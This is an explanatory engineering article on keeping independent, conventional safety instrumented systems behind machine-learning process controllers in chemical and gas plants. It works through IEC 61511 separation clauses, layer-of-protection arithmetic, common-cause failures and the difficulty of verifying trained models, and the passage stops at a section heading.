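# Independent safety instrumented systems behind machine-learning control of industrial plants

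## What is a safety instrumented system, and where does machine learning sit in a plant?

A safety instrumented system (SIS) automatically shuts down an industrial process, or part of one, when the process becomes dangerous. Refineries, chemical works and gas plants rely on these systems to prevent explosions, fires and toxic releases. An SIS has sensors that measure the process, a logic solver that decides whether to act, and final elements, usually shutdown valves or motor breakers, that carry out the action. Another system, the basic process control system (BPCS), keeps pressures, temperatures and flows at their proper values from minute to minute. In a large plant, the BPCS is usually a distributed control system (DCS), in which many controllers share a network with the operators' screens. An international standard, IEC 61511, sets out how companies should design, test and maintain the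 SIS, and how separate it should be from the BPCS.

Machine learning has entered plants through the basic process control system (BPCS). At a few sites, a controller trained on simulations now moves valves that operators used to move by hand, and suppliers sell models that search plant data for signs of faults. Engineers accept this partly because the safety instrumented system (SIS) backs it up with conventional logic and its own instruments. How far they can rely on the SIS depends on how it works and how it fails.

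### A demand on a pressurised vessel

In a simple example, a vessel holds a process fluid under pressure, and feed enters through a pipe with two valves. The BPCS adjusts the control valve to hold the pressure at its setpoint. The shutdown valve stays fully open during normal operation, and only the SIS moves it. On top of the vessel is a relief valve, a mechanical device that has no program and needs no electricity. It opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, at a fixed level, and releases the contents to a flare or some other safe place.

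Now suppose that the thin line connecting the control system's pressure transmitter to the vessel plugs with solids, and the transmitter keeps reading below the real pressure. The controller opens the control valve to raise the pressure. The real pressure climbs, but the reading stays low, so the controller opens the valve further. Unless an operator notices from other instruments that something is wrong, the pressure rises until the SIS has to act. Engineers call such an occasion a demand.

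The SIS has its own transmitter on its own connection to the vessel. The transmitter turns the pressure into an electrical signal, and the logic solver compares that signal with a fixed limit, the trip point. If the signal exceeds the trip point, the logic solver cuts the current to a small solenoid valve that had been keeping compressed air on the shutdown valve's actuator. The air escapes, a spring closes the shutdown valve, and the feed stops. If the shutdown valve sticks, the pressure keeps rising until the relief valve opens.

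Each such protective action, from sensor to valve, is called a safety instrumented function (SIF), and an SIS in a real plant performs many of them. The 2003 guidance on applying IEC 61511, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued unchanged as *Functional safety* (2008), gives the example of a SIF that closes a named valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a named vessel reaches 100 bar. The trip point has to be above the vessel's normal operating range and below the pressure that creates the hazard, with room for measurement error and the time the valve takes to close.

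An automatic shutdown by the SIS is called a trip, and the condition it leads to is the safe state. For the vessel, the safe state is reached when the feed stops. In general, designers must specify for every SIF which flows stop or start, which valves open or close, and what the pumps, compressors and agitators do, sometimes in a set order. A cooling water valve, for example, may well have to open. After a trip, the plant should normally restart only when an operator resets the function by hand. Otherwise the feed would resume as soon as the pressure fell, even though the line was still plugged.

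Because cutting power causes the trip, a broken wire or a failed power supply also closes the valve. Some functions instead need power to act, and a broken wire can disable them without anyone noticing, so engineers normally run the wiring for these functions separately from the BPCS wiring.

The SIS is one of several layers of protection. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American committee for IEC 61511 since 1994, describes the layers in a podcast on the standard. The BPCS and the operators who supervise it are closest to the process. The next layers are meant to prevent accidents and include alarms that call for an operator's action, relief valves and the SIS. Further out are measures that only make an accident less severe, such as water curtains and scrubbers, and then the fire brigades of the plant and the town. The vessel has a relief valve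 behind the SIS, but many hazards have no such backup, and for those the SIS is the last layer that can prevent the accident. For example, when the flow through a furnace tube stops, the tube overheats and can burst, and a relief valve does little to prevent that.

### Why a dormant system can fail unnoticed

The control valve on the vessel moves all day, so if it sticks, the pressure drifts and someone investigates. The shutdown valve may stand open for a year or more, and one that has seized open looks the same as one that is ready to close. A transmitter stuck at a normal reading is just as hard to spot. Failures that trip the plant are obvious because the plant shuts down, but dangerous failures stay hidden until someone tests the safety function or a process upset requires it to act.

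Engineers therefore carry out proof tests, which exercise the function on purpose to find hidden faults. Some companies test every SIF once a year. Others wait for a planned shutdown, perhaps every three years, and may have to install more redundant equipment to justify the longer gap. The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards document warns that testing the logic solver and the field devices separately does not test the whole path. However, testing the whole path means closing the shutdown valve, which stops production. A common compromise is to move the valve part of the way while the plant runs and leave the full stroke for the next shutdown.

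Batch processes offer a neater solution, because normal operation can test the valve. In one worked example from the same guidance, a SIF closes the feed valve to a batch reactor when pressure is high. The valve already closes once per batch, about every eight hours, and the software checks each time that it has closed. If a check fails, or a week passes without one, the valve stays shut and an alarm sounds. Few continuous plants could follow this rule, because they would have to close the valve at least once a week.

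Testing and repair also require bypasses. A bypass keeps the plant running while a technician works on part of the SIF, for instance by holding the logic solver's input at a normal value. During a bypass, protection is reduced or absent. Plants control bypasses with key locks, passwords and alarms because a forgotten bypass, like a seized valve, can prevent the SIF from acting when needed.

Trips cost money, so companies have a standing incentive to leave a bypass in place or soften a trip. Marszal gives the example of a fired heater, a furnace that heats a liquid flowing through tubes. After a trip, operators have to purge the firebox and go through a lighting sequence, and they may also have to restart a distillation column downstream. Some companies therefore delay the trip on low flow and let the BPCS turn the burners down to a minimum in the meantime. The delay can be defensible because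 the tubes usually take many minutes or longer to overheat, but it makes protection depend partly on the BPCS and on any software with authority over the burners.

### Relays, fixed electronics and programmable safety controllers

The oldest kind of logic solver is a set of relays. A relay is a switch that a small current holds in position. In a relay version of the vessel's SIF, a pressure switch on the vessel opens at the trip point, the relay coil loses its current, and the relay's contact cuts power to the solenoid valve. The logic is the wiring, so changing it takes a person with tools at the cabinet. Relays have little self-diagnosis, though, so a contact that has welded shut stays hidden until the next proof test. A plant with hundreds of functions also needs a lot of cabinet space for its relays.

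Fixed electronics replace the moving contacts with solid-state circuits, which can test themselves with short pulses while in service. Their function still depends on the installed modules and the wiring between them. Relays and fixed electronics both count as hardwired because neither has a program that anyone could change over a network.

A programmable safety controller is a computer that runs protective logic, which an engineer writes on a workstation and loads into it. Suppliers restrict the programming language and provide approved blocks for common tasks, such as comparing readings from several transmitters, to reduce errors. One controller can serve many SIFs, check its own circuits continuously and record the order of events in a trip. According to *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020), the SIS and the BPCS now typically share a basic design, a programmable controller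 with processor cards and input and output cards.

Many of these controllers rely on redundancy and voting. "1oo2" means that one of two channels is enough to cause a trip, and "2oo3" means that two of three must agree. If the vessel has three safety transmitters in a 2oo3 vote, the plant keeps running when one fails high, and the other two can still close the valve when one fails low. A 1oo2 pair can also still trip after one dangerous failure, but it causes more nuisance trips because either transmitter can shut the plant down by failing high.

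A controller with triple redundancy also applies voting to its processors. Three of them read the inputs, run the protective program and vote on the output, so a hardware fault in one does not change the result. Because all three run the same program, voting does not detect a mistake in that program or a deliberate change to it. The Triton attackers of 2017 reached a controller of this type. A buyer who takes "triple redundant" to mean "three times as secure" is mistaken, because triple redundancy was not designed to stop such attackers.

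Programmable controllers also make it easy to connect the SIS to the BPCS. Tantawy and colleagues report that the two systems generally have separate sensors, computing devices, valves and power supplies, but that the data link is an exception. Operators want to see the safety transmitters' readings on their ordinary screens, and the BPCS can get those readings only through the SIS. Many plants therefore connect the two systems through the control network or a dedicated serial cable. A relay-based SIS can also send signals to the BPCS, but it cannot be reprogrammed over the connection.

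### What the learned parts do

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese supplier of control systems, distinguishes three degrees of authority that a learned controller can have over the process. The controller may set valve positions directly, enter setpoints that conventional control loops then follow, or only suggest setpoints to an operator.

In November 2026 the chemical company Evonik described a system with the least authority, one that only advises operators. Evonik's subsidiary Oxeno simulated more than a million operating states of its plants, trained fast models on the results, and now shows operators at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium which operating point would use the least energy. In the initial applications, steam consumption per tonne fell by about six percent. A bad suggestion from such a model has no effect on the vessel until somebody accepts it, whereas a bad output from a controller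 that moves the valve takes effect at once.

Learned detectors are models that flag faults or attacks but do not control the valves. A typical one learns how the plant's measurements normally move together and raises an alert when they stop, often while each reading is still inside its alarm limits. ControlRooms, a company in Texas, launched a product of this kind in September 2026, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. On the vessel, a good detector might catch the plugged line because the feed flow no longer fits the pressure, while a bad one might miss it or raise so many false alarms that the operators start ignoring them.

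Systems that detect problems in a plant are increasingly able to act on them too. In June 2026 Honeywell (2026) introduced a platform whose AI agents detect abnormal situations and act on the operator's behalf to resolve them. It has had a live trial at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. In several pilots, its predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm incident. Honeywell expects the platform to let less experienced operators run plants as veterans would. Its announcement contains nothing about the SIS.

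Language models mostly serve as interfaces. An engineer or operator types a request in ordinary language, and the model turns it into a query of the plant's data, a proposed setpoint or controller code. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the American cybersecurity agency and partners in six other countries, describes language models as typically running in a plant's business networks and predictive models as running closer to the process. A language model can cause harm indirectly, through a person who trusts its answer or a controller that runs its code.

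### Two plants where a learned controller runs the process

The best documented case is an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which makes synthetic rubber and its raw material, butadiene. In one distillation column, the operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control had not managed to do this. Yokogawa trained a controller on a simulator of the plant using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. For six months, the operators entered the controller's proposals by hand if they agreed with them. The controller then ran the column by itself for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

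Yokogawa (2023) announced that the company had formally adopted the controller after about a year of operation, and that steam use was 40 percent lower than under manual control. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), which Yokogawa sponsored, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said the controller had run for more than four years without problems attributable to the model.

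Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Fixed rules limited the controller's outputs, the existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant staff said that "our plant is equipped with safety instrumentation" and that they could return to normal control at any time. The staff also recalled operators phoning during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023) that the existing interlocks and other safety functions had reassured the operators.

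The other case involves a more dangerous process, acid gas removal, which uses an amine solvent to strip carbon dioxide and highly poisonous hydrogen sulphide out of raw natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several learned controllers were jointly running this process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Early results showed that it used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less electricity. Yokogawa connected the controllers to the plant's existing control system "to leverage the safety functions of the existing plant".

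These statements are encouraging, but they don't make clear whether the interlocks are separate from the control system. An interlock is any logic that blocks or forces an action when some condition holds, and it can run inside the DCS, next to the learned controller. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement lists interlocking among the features of its control system and mentions that the system can work alongside an SIS. "Existing interlocks" may therefore mean a separate SIS, logic in the BPCS, or both. The staff member's remark about safety instrumentation makes a real SIS at Yokkaichi likely, but none of these accounts describes how it is separated from the control system or how often it has tripped since the learned controller took over. Four quiet years are good evidence about the controller but weak evidence about the barrier, which may rarely have had to act.

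The case for confidence is that the SIS acts on the vessel's pressure, whatever caused it. A plugged line, an operator's slip and a learned controller in a situation outside its training can all produce the same high reading, and the shutdown valve closes on that reading. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, includes this arrangement in its scope, describing it as the use of non-AI safety functions to protect equipment under AI control. If the last barrier is separate and conventional, errors in the learned parts are unlikely to cause an accident, though they still can, because a shutdown valve sometimes sticks. This conclusion holds only if the barrier's failures are independent of the controller's.

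## What independence does IEC 61511 require, and how much risk reduction rests on it?

IEC 61511 requires the SIS to be independent enough that a BPCS failure does not reduce the SIS's reliability below the level required for the hazard. It does not require complete separation or hardwired logic. A company can comply using a programmable safety controller on the same network as the control system. The two systems may even share a transmitter or valve if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

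The first edition of IEC 61511 dates from 2003, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' version of it is free to read. The second edition, published in 2016 and amended in 2017, is still current. Its foreword lists new requirements on security and longer rules on how far the BPCS counts as protection. The full set of IEC 61511 documents that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026) published in February includes technical reports from 2018 and 2020 but no newer version of the requirements. The parent standard, IEC 61508, which governs the makers of safety equipment, is under revision, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists its third edition as expected in early 2027.

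### The vessel in a layer of protection analysis

Independence matters so much because engineers often estimate risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of protection layers. The standard leaves the method of risk analysis open, but many companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). LOPA starts with an initiating event that could lead to an accident and estimates how often it happens. It then multiplies this frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each layer that could stop the accident.

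For the pressurised vessel, the initiating event is a pressure control failure, such as the plugged transmitter line, at a frequency of 0.1 times a year. Two layers then protect the vessel, the SIF that closes the shutdown valve and the relief valve, which has a PFD of 0.01. Suppose the company tolerates a rupture no more than once in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year. The standard doesn't set such a target. According to Marszal in the Kenexis podcast, some countries set numerical limits on fatal accidents, while the United States leaves the judgment to the operating companies.

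With the relief valve alone, the vessel would rupture 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, 100 times the tolerable rate, so the SIF must reduce the risk by a factor of at least 100. The standard sorts SIFs into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by their average PFD. SIL 1 covers PFDs from 0.1 down to 0.01, and both limits are ten times lower at each higher level. Engineers often use the inverse of the PFD, the risk reduction factor, which for SIL 2 lies between 100 and 1,000.

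How good the SIF is depends on how often it fails unnoticed and how long a failure can stay hidden. Assume that the whole path from transmitter to valve has a rate λ of dangerous undetected failures of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and that technicians test it fully every T = 8,760 hours, or once a year. At a time t after a test, the probability that the SIF has already failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. It climbs in almost a straight line from zero just after one test to λT, about 0.0088, just before the next. The average is half of that:

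PFD ≈ λT/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

This is a SIL 2 function with a risk reduction factor of about 230. The frequency of ruptures is then

0.1 × 0.0044 × 0.01 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year

or about one in 230,000 years, which is less than half the target.

The margin is smaller than it looks. If the company tested the SIF every three years, its PFD would rise to 0.013, and the vessel would miss the target at 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ ruptures a year. The formula also assumes that a test finds every hidden fault. If the yearly test missed a tenth of them, and they stayed hidden until an overhaul ten years later, the PFD would be 0.0083 and the vessel would barely meet the target. The calculation also covers only one initiating event. Two more causes of overpressure with the same frequency and the same layers would bring the total to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ ruptures a year, which is above the target.

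The formula also applies only when demands are rare. The guidance that IEC (2003) published with the first edition treats more than about one demand a year as frequent. Above that rate, the designer should specify the SIF by its rate of dangerous failures per hour, because a demand is likely to follow a failure before the next test. A learned controller that upset the process much more often would therefore change the calculation method as well as the demand rate.

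If the relief valve failed whenever the SIF did, it would add no protection, and the vessel would rupture 0.1 × 0.0044 = 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, 44 times the target. The relief valve's risk reduction factor of 100 therefore depends on the two layers failing independently. The SIF's own factor of 230 similarly depends on its failures being independent of the initiating event. A PFD of 0.0044 is the probability that the SIF is broken at a random moment, so it does not apply if whatever upset the control system also disabled the SIF.

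### How separate the SIS has to be

The main clause on separation, 11.2.4, applies to any plant whose BPCS does not itself meet IEC 61511, which in practice is nearly every plant. The 2016 wording, which Marszal reads aloud in the Kenexis podcast, requires designers to keep the SIS separate from and independent of the BPCS, but only as far as needed to protect the safety integrity of the SIS. Marszal calls this qualification backpedalling. The 2003 text has almost the same condition but places the duty on the design of the BPCS.

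Two notes under the clause relax it further. The systems may exchange operating information as long as this does not compromise the SIS, and the BPCS may use SIS devices if a BPCS failure cannot compromise a SIF. The SIS sends readings to the operators' screens, and Marszal mentions that commands to bypass a function, or to reset it after a trip, routinely travel the other way. An accidental bypass is a dangerous failure of the SIS, so the design must ensure that a BPCS fault cannot cause one.

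Clause 11.2.2 covers the reverse case, where the SIS also runs non-safety functions. A common example is a limit switch that raises an alarm when the shutdown valve has not moved as commanded. All hardware and software that could harm a SIF then counts as part of the SIS and has to meet the requirements for the highest SIL among the functions it could affect. A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text comes close to defining adequate independence here: neither a failure of the non-safety functions nor "programming access" to their software can cause a dangerous failure of a SIF. To follow this note, a company would have to check who can change the program as well as what can fail.

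These clauses do not favour relays over computers. According to the introduction to the 2017 consolidated edition, the standard covers electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems alike, and users of other technologies should follow the same basic principles. The closest provision to a hardwired path is clause 11.2.8 of the 2003 edition. It requires a manual means of operating the SIS's final elements, such as an emergency stop button, that does not depend on the logic solver, unless the plant's safety requirements specification directs otherwise.

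### Sharing a transmitter or a valve

Companies most often want to share sensors and valves, because a second set costs money and needs maintenance. In its 2003 wording, clause 11.2.10 forbids the BPCS from using a device that belongs to a SIF if the device's failure would upset the control and so place a demand on that same SIF, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The clause therefore allows a control room screen to show the safety transmitter's reading, but the BPCS may not use that reading to control the pressure without such an analysis.

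Suppose the vessel's control loop and SIF share one transmitter, and a quarter of the control failures start there. Each time the transmitter sticks at a low reading, the controller opens the control valve, and the SIF, which gets the same reading, doesn't trip. The relief valve is then the only protection left against 0.025 demands a year, which gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ ruptures a year, 25 times the target. Sharing one valve between control and shutdown would cause the same problem, because if it stuck open, the pressure would rise and the SIF couldn't close it.

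The 2016 edition reworded this clause but did not ban sharing. In the Kenexis podcast, Marszal advises a company that wants to share components to prove numerically that it can, using a fault tree. This is a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of component failures. The shared transmitter appears in two branches, but the software counts its failure only once, which plain LOPA cannot do. *Analysis of a Complex Protection Scheme with Component Sharing between Protection Layers* takes this approach for a batch reactor, using a LOPA to identify the shared components and then building a model that includes them.

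### How far the BPCS counts as protection

The BPCS causes many demands, but it also prevents accidents, because it can raise alarms and run its own interlocks, such as the one that turns a furnace down when flow is low. The standard limits both how reliable the analysis may assume the BPCS to be and how much protection the analysis may credit to it.

The first limit, in clause 8.2.2, applies to the BPCS as a cause. Analysts may not assume that a control loop's dangerous failures are rarer than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years. Most companies round this to 0.1 a year, the figure used for the vessel. The limit is also the upper bound of the SIL 1 failure range for functions that work continuously, so a company that claims a lower rate is in effect claiming a safety-rated controller and has to design and maintain it as one.

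Marszal says in the Kenexis podcast that this clause draws more complaints than any other in the standard, and he agrees that the figure is pessimistic. By that figure, a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten such failures a year, more than most plants see. He defends it anyway, partly because people can alter a control loop or switch it to manual without the formal review that a change to the SIS needs. The same limit applies to a learned controller in the BPCS, although it isn't based on data from learned controllers.

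The second limit is on the risk reduction factor of the BPCS as a protection layer, which must be below 10 in the 2003 edition and no more than 10 under clause 9.3.2 of the 2016 edition. If the "existing interlocks" at a plant like Yokkaichi ran inside the control system, a LOPA could credit them with a factor of 10 at most, whereas a SIL 2 function in a separate SIS would provide a factor of 100 to 1,000. A learned detector that warns the operators would also be limited to 10, unless the company designed the whole chain, including the operators' response, to IEC 61511.

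Clause 9.3.4, new in 2016, limits how many BPCS layers an analysis may credit in one accident scenario. The limit is one if a BPCS failure is the initiating event and two if the cause is something else, such as a failed pump. Marszal explains in the Kenexis podcast that, according to his fault tree calculations, two BPCS layers that share only the processor can still reach a combined risk reduction factor of 100. He says a third layer cannot raise the total to 1,000 because of failures in the shared processor.

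The BPCS layer also has to be independent of the initiating event. On the vessel, a high-pressure interlock in the BPCS gets no credit for risk reduction if it reads the plugged transmitter. An alarm from another transmitter could be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 if the operators have the time and training to respond. That transmitter must not be part of the control loop or, under the guidance from IEC, the SIS.

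It is less clear how much of the control system the alarm may share with the failed loop. In an example from the same guidance, the extra layer has its own controller, transmitter and valve. Marszal accepts a shared processor if the sensors, the input and output cards and the final devices are separate. The 2016 edition lists the processor, networks, engineering tools, operator screens and bypass tools among the things a company can examine, but leaves the answer to judgment.

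Many control systems have a second processor on hot standby, which is meant to take over when the first one fails. Suppliers call this redundancy, but according to a note in the 2016 edition, the backup is not independent, because the two processors share firmware, diagnostics and other parts. Marszal points out that the backup takes over only if the system detects that the first processor has failed.

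### The security assessment added in 2016

*Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) lists two new security requirements in the standard's second edition. Clause 8.2.4 requires the company to assess the security vulnerabilities of the SIS. The assessment must describe the devices it covers, the threats, and the consequences and likelihood of an attack. It must also consider every phase from design to maintenance, determine whether the plant needs further risk reduction, and record the measures taken. Clause 11.2.12 requires the design of the SIS to be resilient against the risks identified in the assessment.

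Control Global's *Secure the SIS* describes clause 8.2.4 as a general outline with little on how to perform the assessment. The notes refer to other standards for the method, chiefly IEC 62443 on the security of industrial control systems. According to the notes, the plant's owner may be responsible for the assessment instead of the supplier, since the owner usually has the necessary information. In the Kenexis podcast, Marszal adds that the further risk reduction may be a physical safeguard instead of a security product. Neither clause requires a company to disconnect the SIS from the control network or changes the LOPA calculation, which has no term for an attacker who upsets the process and disables the SIF at the same time.

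### From separate systems to a common controller

The standard requires sufficient independence, so compliant plants can differ greatly. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance for companies that buy and run these systems, distinguishes four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Logic solvers | Connection between SIS and BPCS | Engineering workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Separate, often from different suppliers | None | Separate |
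| Interfaced | Separate | Simple data link, typically one that cannot carry traffic to other networks | Separate |
| Integrated | Separate | Common network | Separate or shared |
| Common | One controller for both, sometimes with separate processors | Inside the controller, sometimes with shared racks for input and output cards | Most likely shared |

In 2017 the association called the air gap a legacy concept and said that integrated systems were becoming more widespread but common controllers were still rare. All four arrangements can use equipment certified to IEC 61508 by a third party, so a buyer cannot tell from a certificate how separate the control and safety systems are.

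Besides guarding against hardware faults, separating the BPCS from the SIS lets engineers change the BPCS, which they do far more often, without reopening the safety case each time. It also makes the SIS easier to test, assess and protect against unauthorised access. With an air gap, using different suppliers and design teams gives some assurance that the two systems do not contain the same mistake, even if nobody has looked for it. An integrated system often comes from one supplier, who has to deliberately build in differences between the two systems and have a third party check them.

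The association's warnings about integrated and common systems mostly concern people and access. The same engineers may design, modify and maintain both systems, so it recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures. A shared workstation normally has access protection to prevent inadvertent changes to the SIS, and a plant can still buy a separate one for each system. Security risk grows with each step of integration. With a common controller, the SIS and BPCS programs may run on the same processor, and the association concedes that independence is then harder to demonstrate.

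### What the layers share without anyone noticing

Even an air-gapped SIS shares much with the BPCS, including the process fluid. The vessel's two transmitters have separate connections, but Marszal warns in the Kenexis podcast that separate connections can plug at the same time and for the same reason, because they are in the same process service. The relief valve is exposed to plugging too. Both the 2003 and 2016 editions of IEC 61511 include the example question of whether plugging could affect relief valves as well as SIS sensors.

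Losing power or compressed air trips the vessel's SIF, so the SIFs to check are those that need power to act. For these, the 2003 edition requires a backup supply and a way to detect lost power and broken circuits. Air lines can still cause dangerous failures. IEC lists freezing among the common causes, and ice can trap the air that has to escape before the valve can close.

Other shared causes come from how people work, and a drawing that shows two separate cabinets won't reveal them. A technician who calibrates both transmitters against the same faulty gauge makes both read low. One bypass switch may disable several devices. If a specification gives the wrong trip point, both systems built from it will have the same error. When the systems share a network or workstation, one mistake or stolen password can compromise both.

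Clause 9.4 of the 2016 edition (9.5 in the 2003 edition) requires companies to look for such causes and assess whether common cause failures between the layers, and between the layers and the BPCS, are rare enough compared with the risk reduction they need. The assessment considers independence, diversity, physical separation and the common causes themselves. It may generally be qualitative, so a small group of engineers with a checklist can satisfy the clause. According to a note in the 2003 edition, the first risk analysis may miss common causes because nobody has designed the SIS yet, in which case the company has to revisit the result.

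### Putting a number on shared causes

Engineers usually quantify a shared cause with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables the components meant to back it up. They mostly apply it to identical devices within one layer, such as two transmitters of the same model, but the idea also works between layers.

An example from the IEC guidance shows why duplicating an SIS is a poor way to improve safety. The SIS in the example has triple transmitters, triple processors and two shutdown valves, with a PFD of 3.05 × 10⁻⁴, or a risk reduction factor of about 3,300. According to the guidance, two of these would not achieve the combined factor of over ten million that multiplication gives, because they would have the same technology, specification and maintenance. It suggests instead adding a much simpler second system made of one switch, a relay and one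 valve, with a PFD of 7.7 × 10⁻³. The pair would have a risk reduction factor of about 430,000 in theory and somewhat less in practice.

The guidance gives no β for either pair, so the values here are assumed. If 5 percent of the first system's failures also disabled its twin, the duplicate pair would achieve a risk reduction factor of about 65,000. If 1 percent also disabled the relay system, the mixed pair would achieve about 190,000. The cheap relay system is about 25 times more likely to fail than the twin, but it would add more protection because fewer of the first system's failures would also disable it.

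On the vessel, a shared cause can enter in two places. The first is between the SIF and the relief valve, for example when solids plug both the SIS transmitter's line and the inlet of the relief valve. If a fraction β of the SIF's failures also disables the relief valve, the frequency of ruptures becomes

0.1 × [β × 0.0044 + (1 − β) × 0.0044 × 0.01]

The second is between the control failure and the SIF, for example when solids plug both transmitter lines. If a fraction c of the control failures also disables the SIF, the frequency is

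0.1 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.0044] × 0.01

| Shared fraction (β or c) | Ruptures per year if SIF and relief valve share a cause | Ruptures per year if control failure and SIF share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The vessel misses its target of 10⁻⁵ once β exceeds about 1.3 percent, or once c exceeds about 0.6 percent, which is one control failure in about 180. A plant with 0.1 control failures a year would see such a case about once in 1,800 years, so its own records can never confirm that it meets the limit. A single cause that upset the control, disabled the SIF and blocked the relief valve together would make the vessel miss its target if it accounted for just one control failure in 18,000.

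These fractions are assumptions, and the true ones depend on the fluid and the design. With a clean, dry gas, plugging may hardly matter. But this vessel's fluid has already plugged one transmitter line, so it may plug the second too. Comparing the two readings reveals a plugged line unless both lines plugged together at the same pressure. A pressure sensor of a different design, less prone to plugging, would probably protect this vessel better than a second SIS transmitter of the same kind.

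On the other hand, the pessimistic rate of control failures leaves some margin. If the pressure control actually failed once in 50 years instead of once in 10, the expected rate would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ ruptures a year even with c at 5 percent, only just over the target. But this margin comes from a rule about control loops, and nobody sized it to cover shared causes. A company that argues the rate down to a more realistic figure, as engineers in LOPA meetings often want to, uses up the margin and then depends on having judged the independence correctly.

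## Why keep learned components out of the final barrier?

Engineers keep learned components out of the SIS because they can check fixed logic in ways they can't check a trained model. They can compare fixed logic with a written requirement, test nearly everything it does, estimate how often the whole function will fail, and control every change. The LOPA for the vessel depends on these checks because engineers must be able to show how they arrived at the PFD of 0.0044. The argument is weaker for hazards that no simple rule can detect, where a learned detector can add a trip alongside the fixed function.

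### A written requirement

When the pressure exceeds the trip point, the vessel's SIF must close the shutdown valve within 5 seconds. That sentence is the whole requirement, so a reviewer, or an auditor ten years later, can check the program against it.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged reissue of ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, explains that in a trained model, the training data and the loss function (the score that training tries to minimise) replace the specification. Nobody can point to the part of the model that carries out a particular requirement. The report also warns that "what is not in the data cannot be learned." This is a problem for a safety function because a well-run plant almost never enters the states in which the function must act. If a vessel's control system fails 0.1 times a year, five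 years of records would more likely than not contain no demand on the safety function. Simulation can add examples, but only of accidents that somebody thought to simulate.

Engineers also normally verify each SIF separately. They could not do this if one model covered several hazards, because further training on one hazard can change how the model handles the others. Improving the low-flow trip on a furnace might weaken the high-pressure trip on a vessel, and only a full retest would have a chance of revealing this.

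### Testing nearly everything

Suppose the vessel has three safety transmitters, and each sends a 12-bit number, which can take 4,096 values. The logic compares each number with the trip point and takes a 2oo3 vote on the results. A test script can try every value on every comparison, which takes 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 tests, and then all eight combinations of votes. The three inputs have about 69 billion combinations, but 12,296 tests cover the logic because the comparisons don't affect one another.

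Actual safety programs contain timers, bypasses and start-up sequences, so nobody tests every state. The firmware of a programmable safety controller is also far too large to test exhaustively, so the buyer relies on the supplier's development process and certificate. The protective logic itself is usually still small enough to test thoroughly.

A model that reads 20 such sensors has 4,096²⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁷², and more if its inputs include changes in the readings over time. Twenty fixed limits would need only about 82,000 tests, because each limit is a separate comparison. A neural network does not split up this way. According to TR 5469, testing conventional software is efficient because the structure of the program roughly matches the structure of the problem, and most data-driven models lack this match. Tests can therefore cover only a sample of a model's inputs, and the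 model can be wrong between two tested inputs that it handled correctly. TR 5469 cites research in which small, seemingly random changes to an input made deep networks give wrong answers, and notes that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence.

### An estimate of how often it fails

The vessel's PFD was calculated from the hardware's failure rate and the time between tests, so it does not account for mistakes in the logic. Functional safety standards class these mistakes as systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions occur. Engineers try to remove them through review and testing instead of assigning them a rate. This approach is defensible when the logic consists of three comparisons and a vote. A trained model will almost always have some errors left, so someone has to estimate how often they would cause a failure.

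TR 5469 describes what such an estimate can deliver. For a given distribution of inputs, engineers can calculate a confidence interval for the error rate, but they cannot obtain a hard upper bound. If a model handles n independent demands without a miss, they can be 95 percent confident that its probability of missing one is below p when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

Showing that the model's probability of missing a demand is below 0.01, the upper limit of SIL 2, takes about 300 demands without a miss, or about 470 with one miss. Showing that it is below the upper limit of SIL 3 takes about 3,000 without a miss. These figures cover only the logic. If the model just met 0.01, the transmitter and valve would add 0.0044, bringing the function's PFD to about 0.014, and the vessel's rupture rate would exceed its target of 10⁻⁵ a year.

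At 0.1 demands a year, the vessel would take 3,000 years to produce 300 real demands. A simulator could produce 300 in an afternoon, but simulated demands are good evidence only if they resemble real ones. If the simulator leaves out plugged lines, the model could pass all 300 tests and then miss the accident this vessel is most likely to have.

### Control over changes

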